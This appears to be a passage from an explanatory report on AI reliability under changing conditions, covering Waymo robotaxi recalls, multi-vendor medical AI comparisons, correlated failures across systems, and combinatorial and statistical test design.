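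The benefit in stomach examinations also shrank when more hospitals took part. In a trial at one centre, the software cut the share of tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%, so they found 93.9% instead of 72.7%, or 29% more. In a later trial with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals, doctors found tumours in 1.42% of people examined with the software and 1.25% of those examined without it. That is about 14% more, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison is rough because the trials measured different things. Doctors at the 24 hospitals may have missed fewer tumours to begin with, or the first result may have been partly luck.

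### The conditions a driving system is built for

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. It may specify a geographic area, road types, a speed range, weather and time of day. Like the list of cameras on a retinal device's label, it sets the limits of the maker's claims.

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so the company must keep it inside the domain or make it stop safely at the edge. Stopping has its own risks. Robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. The company can easily enforce limits on area and road type with a map. But floods, roadworks and police officers directing traffic can appear without notice on a road that was inside the domain an hour earlier, and the car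 has to recognise the change itself.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States and accounts for most of the documented failures. This is partly because it has far more cars on the road than competitors such as Zoox and Tesla, so its record cannot show that its system is worse than theirs.

### Floods and closed lanes

In April 2026, two empty Waymo cars drove into high water in San Antonio, Texas. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a creek swept one of them away, and crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles to change their software. Its filing, which the US road safety regulator published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a fault in how the cars respond to flooding they have detected. On faster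 roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, in effect narrowing the operational design domain until better software is ready. The company told the Los Angeles Times that it had "identified an area of improvement" concerning flooded lanes on higher-speed roads and had decided to file a voluntary recall (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

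Waymo's cars had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles after several had entered closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The recall filing, quoted in Just Auto's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue*, gives two possible causes: the car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might give too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The problem affected only cars able to use freeways without a driver. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June.

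Waymo's cars then entered closed freeway lanes again, eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on the recall documents. Cones, patrol cars or work vehicles marked the closures. On 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could go, but three more cars entered a coned-off area on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days and later filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles.

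California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo attributes the entries to unusual circumstances and says that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June update may have reduced the number of entries, but it evidently did not cover every way a road crew can close a lane. The three cases on 9 November also suggest a weakness in narrowing the domain, which keeps cars away from closures only if the company knows where the closures are.

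These events were rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo said in spring that it provided over half a million trips a week, so eleven entries in forty days is roughly one for every 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip was higher, since many trips use only city streets. By its own data, Waymo is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. A system with a good average can still repeat one mistake whenever a particular condition occurs, and an ordinary road test would need an enormous number of trips to find that mistake.

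### Officers and school buses

Another recall in November 2026 followed a collision in May. According to Tiền Phong, a police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software stopped applying an order once it could no longer see the person who gave it. The company says this was the only crash it could link to the fault, and that it finished updating the cars on 6 November.

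Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses, which is illegal in the US while the bus's red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove past while its stop arm was still out. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

Most of the violations came after the software was replaced on 5 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, so a fault in that software may not fully explain them. The filing limits the problem to software released from 20 August 2025 and since replaced, which suggests a fault in the device rather than a new environment. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had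 made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

In the flood, officer and school bus cases, the car responded to the hazard and then drove on. Training on more pictures of water or buses would probably not have prevented these failures, which concern how long a car should wait and what it should assume when it cannot see. Developers can test these decisions only with whole sequences of events.

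### Whether training on many sites helps

An obvious remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to collect training data from many places. Two well-known benchmarks test this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed from seven image collections, each with several sources or styles, and left one source at a time out of training. When they tuned everything with equal care, none of the many special methods meant to improve results on an unfamiliar source clearly beat ordinary training on all the remaining data together. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built WILDS from ten datasets with differences found in real life, including tissue samples from several hospitals and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models did substantially worse at unfamiliar sites, and the special methods again failed to close the gap.

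Later results in medicine are more encouraging. Suleman and colleagues describe a federated learning project with 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. The shared models did better on outside data than models from single hospitals, though part of that gain could come from the number of images rather than the variety of their sources. In another project, a model trained on a mixture of image types and views was up to 8% more accurate in unfamiliar conditions than specialised models.

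Suleman and colleagues also conclude from their six studies that models trained at several centres lose less performance on outside data, but their figures support this only weakly. In the first of their two examples, the accuracy of a model that classifies tumours in bone fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however rare, fell more, from 86.8% to 83.4%. In the second, the AUC of the prostate cancer product fell from 0.95 to 0.91. This drop is as large as the one for nasopharyngeal cancer and larger than the one for the COVID-19 model, which fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

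The clearest gain in the review came from artificial data. Brugnara and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis and added synthetic examples made by a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. On outside scans, the AUC was 0.933 with the synthetic lesions and 0.836 without. This comparison is better evidence than one between studies because the task and the outside test stayed the same, though it comes from a single disease.

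Adding training sites can also do harm if the share of ill patients differs between them, because the model can then use the hospital a patient attended to predict illness, as the pneumonia models did. Zech and colleagues' two-hospital model still did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model. The pneumonia experiments therefore support training on data from several sites, with a similar share of ill patients in each site's data.

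For many tasks, nobody has yet made the comparison. Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis*, found that most brain-tumour studies published between 2018 and mid-2025 relied on a single dataset or institution, and few reported a formal test on outside data.

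## Competing products on the same cases, and whether they fail together

A hospital usually cannot retrain a device on data from more sites, but it can buy another maker's product. To judge whether that would help, it needs results for several products on the same cases. Such comparisons are rare, partly because makers can refuse to take part. Those that exist show large differences between products but seldom report whether the products miss the same people, which determines how much protection a second product would give.

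### Seven retinal screening products

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal photographs from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven were in clinical use or had regulatory approval. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the grades the veterans' own eye clinicians had given.

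Experts then regraded 735 of the examinations without seeing the first grades. By this stricter standard, the clinicians had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%, and only algorithm G came close on both. Algorithms E and F reached a sensitivity of 92.7% but raised more false alarms. Algorithm A had the highest specificity, 90.0%, but missed 25.6% of patients with the most advanced disease, while the clinicians missed none. That percentage fits 11 of 43 patients, a sample so small that the true rate could be from about 14% to 40%.

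Different referral thresholds probably explain some of the spread. The veterans' service refers patients with any sign of disease, whereas many others refer only from the moderate stage, so a product tuned for those services would miss mild cases here. However, Lee and colleagues told the companies the rule in advance. Algorithms A, B and C also did worse than the clinicians on moderate or more severe disease, so the referral rule does not explain everything. We cannot tell from the study what explains the rest, because Lee and colleagues did not reveal which company made which algorithm, and most of the makers have not published how they trained them.

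Only five of the 23 companies that Lee and colleagues invited completed their study, and one of four makers declined to join the *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*. If makers with weaker products are more likely to refuse, the range of performance on the market is wider than these studies suggest.

### Two chest X-ray products

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from a Turkish university hospital. Each patient also had a CT scan within 14 days, or within two days for findings that change quickly. Radiologists used the CT scan to confirm each abnormality and then judged whether it was visible on the X-ray. The sensitivities below count only visible abnormalities.

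| Finding | Visible cases | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Specificity, A | Specificity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 127 | 76% | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Nodule (a small, rounded spot) | 195 | 71% | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Fluid around the lung | 482 | 84% | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 20 | 60% | 85% | 99% | 78% |
| Clouded or collapsed lung tissue | 1,157 | 63% | 65% | 93% | 93% |

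Neither product was consistently better. For fluid around the lung, both were right in 85% of cases overall, but which was more accurate depended on the type of X-ray. On standard images, B was slightly more accurate (89.6% versus 86.8%). On portable images, taken at the bedside of very ill patients, A was clearly more accurate (78.0% versus 66.8%), and B's sensitivity was only 44.7%. An intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic in the same hospital could reasonably prefer different products.

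The amount of training data does not explain the results for fractures. The makers say A was trained on more than 300,000 X-rays and B on about 4 million. Both ran at their default thresholds, and different thresholds might have narrowed some of the gaps. Düzgün and colleagues could not test this because the products did not both provide scores or adjustable thresholds.

### Heart monitors and unreadable recordings

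Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Several watches and pocket devices can detect it from a short electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signals. *Clinical Validation of 5 Direct-to-Consumer Wearable Smart Devices to Detect Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) tested five of them on 201 heart patients, 62 of whom had the condition. It compared the devices' results with a 12-lead hospital ECG read by a physician.

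| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inconclusive recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 6 | 85% | 75% | 18% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch 3 | 85% | 75% | 17% |
| Withings Scanwatch | 58% | 75% | 24% |
| Fitbit Sense | 66% | 79% | 21% |
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 79% | 69% | 26% |

The abstract calls the devices comparable, although 58% of 62 patients is about 36 people and 85% is about 53. According to the more specific summary in the American College of Cardiology's *Smart Device Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023), the devices had similar accuracy on recordings that their software could interpret. Inconclusive recordings lowered the figures in the table.

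*Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Wouters, Gruwez and colleagues, 2025) left such recordings out and reported much better results. It tested an Apple Watch, a newer KardiaMobile and two phone apps that measure the pulse through the camera. Among the 30 patients with atrial fibrillation, all four products detected every case with a usable recording, and specificity was 96.4% to 98.9%. Patients could try each device up to three times under supervision. If patients who still had no result are counted as errors, the Apple Watch detected 27 of 30 cases (90%), and the KardiaMobile correctly cleared 81 of 92 people with a normal rhythm (88%). These figures are still higher than in the first study, perhaps because of the repeat attempts or differences in patients and device versions.

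### Face-recognition tests at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger comparisons. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government records, which also supplied the correct identities.

In tests of whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others, depending on the algorithm. With good-quality photographs, they were most common among people from East Asia and from East and West Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matter, but NIST tested finished software without seeing those data and did not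 investigate causes. The results are seven years old and cannot be used to rank today's products, but they show that dozens of developers can make products with much the same weakness.

### The chance that two devices both fail

Differences between products could also be useful. If hospitals buy from several makers, a fault in one maker's product does not affect every hospital, and a second device may catch what the first one misses. How often it does depends on how correlated the two devices' errors are.

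Suppose two devices each fail on a share *p* of cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. Then

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two devices each fail in 10% of cases (*p* = 10%) and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), both fail in 1% of cases. If the correlation is 0.5, both fail in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases, and the second device catches 45% of the first one's failures instead of 90%.

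Dividing by *p*² shows how far an assumption of independence underestimates joint failures, namely by a factor of

1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The factor is 5.5 in this example, but it can be far larger when failures are rare. If each device fails once in 1,000 cases, even a correlation of 0.05 makes joint failures about 51 times as common as they would be if the devices failed independently.

The formula applies when both devices examine the same case. If a health service gives different products to different clinics, only one device examines each patient, so variety changes how many clinics have trouble at once but does not reduce the average number of errors. Suppose ten clinics each face a 2% chance per year that a faulty update disables their device. With one shared product, there is a 2% chance that all ten lose it together. With ten unrelated products, the chance that at least one clinic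 is affected rises to 18%, but a loss at all ten is almost impossible. Variety is useful if patients can go to a clinic whose device still works.

### Shared errors in the chest X-ray results

Düzgün and colleagues report each product's errors separately, but readers can work out how many errors were shared from their statistical tests. The exact McNemar test uses only the cases on which exactly one product was right. If the products are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that was right in any of these cases.

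Product A missed 8 of the 20 visible pneumothoraces and B missed 3, a difference of five. If A alone missed five and B alone missed none, the test gives

*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which matches the published value of 0.063. The next possible split, six against one, would give 0.125. So A must also have missed all three cases that B missed. The same reasoning gives the other figures in this table, where rounding of the published values leaves the last two uncertain by about six cases either way.

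| Error | A | B | Both, if independent | Both, from the published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumothorax | 8 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| False alarm for fracture | 18 | 7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Missed clouded or collapsed tissue | 433 | 407 | 152 | about 152 |
| False alarm for clouded or collapsed tissue | 278 | 267 | 19 | about 69 |

The pneumothorax results correspond to a correlation of about 0.5, though with so few cases, an overlap this large would occur about 5% of the time even if the products' errors were independent. For clouded or collapsed tissue, the products shared no more misses than would be expected if their errors were independent, but more than three times as many false alarms. The correlation between two products can therefore differ by type of error, and a buyer needs the one for the error that matters most. The tissue category also combines several conditions that the two products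 label differently, which may have affected the overlap.

Comparisons without a reference standard cannot detect shared misses. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* ran three commercial products on the same examinations but had no independent reader for all of them, so any nodule that all three products missed went uncounted.

### Programs that failed together

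Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. The method's predicted benefit depends on the assumption that programs written independently will fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used 27 versions written by students at two universities. Each version had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In a million tests, the average version failed about 700 times. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent.

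Voting was still useful. Based on the number of versions that failed in each test, a vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 37 times in a million tests, and a single version would fail 19 times as often. If versions failed independently, though, the vote would fail only about once in a million. The average correlation between two versions' failures was only about 0.02, but it had a large effect because failures were so rare.

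Proponents of the method objected that a more disciplined development process would have prevented many of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain of inaccurate statements about their work and say that they had examined only whether failures were independent. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs. The researchers concluded that using different programming languages would have made little difference.

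Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can establish that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail, because the test would have to run long enough to observe joint failures that are supposed to be extremely rare.

### Hard cases as a common cause

Two devices can fail together without sharing any code or data, simply because some cases are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee described this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given case. If two versions fail independently on each individual case, then across all cases

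P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average of θ. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and never cause a failure, while each version fails on half of the other 20%. The average failure rate is 10%, but both versions fail in 0.2 × 0.5² = 5% of cases, five times the 1% that independence predicts.

Some cases seem to be hard for competing medical devices alike. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, gave two makers' products CT scans with 150 lung nodules. One product missed 19 and the other 22, and most of the nodules each missed were faint, hazy spots that differ little in density from healthy lung. The paper does not give the number missed by both, but some overlap is likely because both products failed mostly on the same small group. Heart monitors may also fail together more often on older patients. In Wouters's study, patients with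 unusable recordings from both an electrical device and a camera app had a median age of 83, compared with 68 for the others.

A second reader with different weaknesses gives better protection. If θ differs between the two readers, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is negative when cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. Joint failures are then rarer than independence predicts. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, the radiologists had trouble with hazy nodules, while the two AI products did worse on large masses, central nodules and patients with several nodules. A radiologist may therefore complement such a product better than a second product would. But Liang found that hazy nodules were the products' main weakness, so a hospital would have to check its own product.

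### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with the method again. Its value now depends partly on whether different language models make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a network design, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when they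 shared neither.

The sample includes many modified copies of a few published models, such as Llama and Qwen, and these copies raise the average similarity. They do not explain why accurate models from different developers are also similar. Those models may have learned from much of the same text, or the questions they still get wrong may be misleading or have incorrect answer keys. The models in the sample date from 2025 or earlier.

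Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers are random, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that figure rises to about 9%. A second model still catches some errors, but a user who assumes the errors are independent will trust agreement too much.

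Using several providers of the same open model adds even less variety. It protects against a faulty server or setting, but not against the model's own errors.

### When a more accurate shared system can do harm

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same system or on very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can reduce the quality of decisions even if the shared system never breaks down and is more accurate than what it replaces.

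A simplified version of their hiring model shows why. Two firms choose in random order from three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own assessor has a 50% chance of ranking that person first, a 25% chance of ranking them second and a 25% chance of ranking them third. An algorithm available to both firms is more accurate, with chances of 56%, 22% and 22%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

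| This firm uses | Other firm uses its assessor | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own assessor | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| The algorithm | 44.8% | 39.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Together they hire the outstanding applicant 78% of the time, compared with 81% if both had kept their assessors. If the algorithm ranks that person too low, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas an assessor might correct it. They would do best, at 83.5%, if one firm used the algorithm and the other used an assessor.

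The result depends on how much better the algorithm is. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first more than 62.5% of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two using their own assessors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there. The paper does not establish how large the loss can be in other models.

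However, an average can hide harm to particular people. If five employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about 3% of applicants are rejected by all five. If all five use the same system and the same threshold, the figure is 50%, although each employer still rejects half. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected under independence. In this example, the ratio is 0.5/0.03125 = 16. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Buying from different companies may therefore help applicants little if the companies trained their products on the same data.

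### One standard product or several

Standardization has practical advantages. Staff learn one device, a single test can draw on cases from every site, and one correction reaches all users. Waymo's recall over flooded roads shows the risk as well as the benefit, because all the cars had the same fault but one software change could correct it in all of them.

Standardization also keeps patients away from the weakest products. If half of the clinics in Lee's study had used the most sensitive algorithm and half the least sensitive, they would have missed about 32% of patients with disease, assuming similar patients at each clinic. If all of them had used the most sensitive one, they would have missed 14%, but probably raised more false alarms. Using different algorithms at different clinics could not make up for this difference, because only one algorithm would read each patient's photographs.

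A single product is the better choice when it is clearly more accurate on the buyer's own cases and the buyer could tolerate a temporary loss of service. Several products make more sense when they are about equally good and a simultaneous failure would be much worse than separate failures at different times, as in a network of emergency departments. A second device on the same case is worthwhile if it catches enough of the first one's errors to justify the extra false alarms. To find out, a buyer has to run both products on the same cases and count the errors they share.

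## How to design reliability tests for many environments

Testers can use a device's error count to estimate how reliable it will be in another clinic or city only if the test included the conditions found there. They cannot try everything, so they have to choose which conditions to combine, how many cases to collect and how many sites to visit.

### Listing what varies

A tester begins by writing down the conditions in which the device is supposed to work. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for developers and auditors, asks for a description of every kind of input the device should process correctly. The description should include examples at the limits and exclude similar uses the device was not designed for. The guideline also asks developers to set and justify target values for several performance measures,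 because a developer who tracks only one can improve it while making the others worse.

The next step is to list the factors that differ between sites. For an imaginary retinal screening device, the list might look like this.

| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A | B | C | D |
| Software version | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Patient's age | under 40 | 40–59 | 60–74 | 75 and over |
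| Room lighting | dark | dim | normal | bright |
| Image quality check | off | lenient | standard | strict |

It is easy to leave something off the list. A list with only the AI product's own versions would have missed the problem in Grampian, where an upgrade to the mammography machines caused the jump in recalls. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) likewise says that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing, the method described next, depends on how well the tester models the inputs and their values.

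Age and lighting vary continuously, so the tester has to divide them into ranges, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. This assumes that any value within a range gives the same test result. Engineers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis, and Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) illustrate it with a car's brakes in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. If one range runs from 0 to 5 km/h, tests at 3.1 km/h and 4.9 km/h should have the same outcome. A tester can check this by trying values near both ends of a range, and split the range if the results differ.

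### Covering every pair of conditions

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and few testers could find suitable patients for all of them. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors occur together in at least one test. Here, 16 tests are enough, and Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists a suitable design. The table below shows one such design. The three digits in each cell give the values of age, lighting and quality check, in that order.

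| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 111 | 234 | 342 | 423 |
| Camera B | 222 | 143 | 431 | 314 |
| Camera C | 333 | 412 | 124 | 241 |
| Camera D | 444 | 321 | 213 | 132 |

The code 431, for example, means patients aged 75 and over, normal lighting and no quality check. Five factors form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 160 combinations. Each test covers ten, so at least 16 tests are needed. This calculation rarely gives the exact minimum. With a sixth factor, it still gives 16, but the minimum rises to 19, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019).

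Some faults occur only when three conditions are combined, and the design can miss them. In the table, camera B photographs the oldest patients only in normal lighting. A device that fails only when camera B photographs those patients in a bright room could therefore pass all 16 tests. The design covers 160 of the 640 possible triples of values, or a quarter, and about 6% of the combinations of four. Covering every triple would take at least 64 tests, because any three factors alone have 4³ = 64 combinations. Factors with fewer values require fewer tests. Ten on–off settings also have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests can cover all their triples.

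Each pair occurs only once in this design, so when a test fails, any of its ten pairs could be the cause. The tester needs to run more tests that separate the pairs to find out which one it was.

### Why pairs often suffice in ordinary software

Studies of past failures support testing factors in pairs. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) summarises NIST's analysis of software faults in 15 years of FDA recall data on medical devices. Of these faults, 65% depended on only one factor, and 96% on one or two. A two-factor fault might occur only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Faults in web browsers and servers tended to involve more factors, but NIST has found none that needed more than six. Kuhn suggests that testing and heavy use remove the simple faults, so those that remain in a mature program involve more factors.

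Those programs followed written rules, and Kuhn lists as an open question whether faults in autonomous systems also involve so few factors. The factors are also hard to count. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash of a self-driving car as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Kuhn counts only the white truck and the bright sky in what appears to be the same crash. A tester who had listed only weather and traffic would not have included the combination.

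Testers can also measure the combinatorial coverage of existing data. Kuhn gives an example with four tests of four on–off factors: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The factors form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 in total. The tests include 19 of these, so coverage is 19/24, or 79%. The tester can then collect data for the missing five.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, applied this idea to a model that looks for aeroplanes in satellite images. One dataset had 21,151 images of Southern California and the other had 10,849 of Northern California. A model trained on the larger, southern dataset did worse on the northern images, whereas a model trained on the northern dataset did just as well on the southern images. The researchers described each image by 12 features, divided each feature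 into three ranges, and calculated

share of new combinations = |*N* \ *C*| / |*N*|,

where *N* is the set of pairs of values in the new data and *C* is the set in the training data. Of the northern pairs, 12% never occurred in the southern images. In the other direction, the figure was only 2%. This fits the results, but two datasets cannot establish a rule, and Kuhn says the link between such figures and accuracy needs much more work. NIST is developing tools and training for this purpose with Virginia Tech, as NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes.

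### Covered does not mean reliable

In conventional software, one successful test of a combination is good evidence that the combination works. This evidence is weaker for a trained model, because two photographs can match on all five listed factors and still get different answers. The model responds to thousands of pixels that the list does not describe. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore object that methods that divide up the inputs ignore the statistical nature of these models. They argue that a test set must be complete, large enough for valid statistics, and representative of how often each condition occurs.

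A combinatorial design is deliberately unrepresentative, because it gives rare conditions as many tests as common ones. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians in sun, cloud and rain, and 20% in fog. If each kind of weather supplies a quarter of the test cases, the detector misses (3 × 2% + 20%)/4 = 6.5%. If fog accounts for 1% of the encounters on real roads, the true figure is

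0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.2%.

Wiesbrock and Großmann propose assigning a probability to each condition and to the dependencies between conditions, so that a tester can weight the results by those probabilities. Somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and they differ from place to place, so buyers need separate results for each condition, as they did for each age group with the fracture detector.

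### How many cases are enough

Some failures are so serious that a tester hopes to see none. If a device fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 cases without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs 473 cases instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1%.

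Testing for rare failures takes a very large number of trials. Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes roughly once in 260,000 trips over forty days. To show that new software does so less often, the company would need about 780,000 trips without an entry. Its service would cover that many in eleven days at half a million trips a week, but a test programme before release could not easily do the same.

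The result also applies only to the conditions sampled. If the tester spreads 300 cases evenly over the 16 combinations in the design above, each combination gets about 19. Even with no failures in those 19, the combination's failure rate could be as high as 15%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% in every combination would take about 4,800 cases in total. If the failure is a missed disease, only patients who have the disease count as cases, so where one patient in ten has it, the tester would have to screen about 3,000 people to get 300 cases.

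Cases from the same source are often not independent. Two photographs of one patient's eyes, or a hundred patients photographed by the same nurse, may succeed or fail together. If cases come in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ within each group, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent cases is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 300 cases, 30 from each of ten clinics, with a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The test is therefore about as informative as one with 122 independent cases, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%.

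### Sampling sites as well as cases

The same problem makes it risky to test thousands of patients at a single hospital. Let τ be the standard deviation of a device's true sensitivity between hospitals, and suppose a tester examines *m* ill patients at each of *k* hospitals. If the average sensitivity is *s*, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

SE = √[τ²/*k* + *s*(1 − *s*)/(*km*)].

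Adding patients reduces only the second term, whereas adding hospitals reduces both. The table uses an average sensitivity of 85% and a τ of five percentage points.

| Hospitals | Ill patients at each | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Testing ten times as many patients at one hospital barely improves the estimate for hospitals in general. The tester would not notice this from the data, because one hospital provides no information about τ, the variation between hospitals. The usual formula assumes that all hospitals are alike, so with 1,000 patients at a single hospital it gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

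If a test covers many hospitals but includes only 20 ill patients at each, testers can't tell whether a particular hospital has a problem. To estimate average performance and also find weak sites, they need a reasonable number of hospitals and of ill patients at each.

### Predicting the result at a new hospital

A hospital that is about to buy a device wants to know its own likely result more than the average. A random-effects model treats the tested hospitals as a sample from a larger population of hospitals, each with its own true sensitivity. If μ is the estimated mean, there are two different 95% intervals:

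- for the mean over all hospitals: μ ± *t* × SE
- for one new hospital: μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

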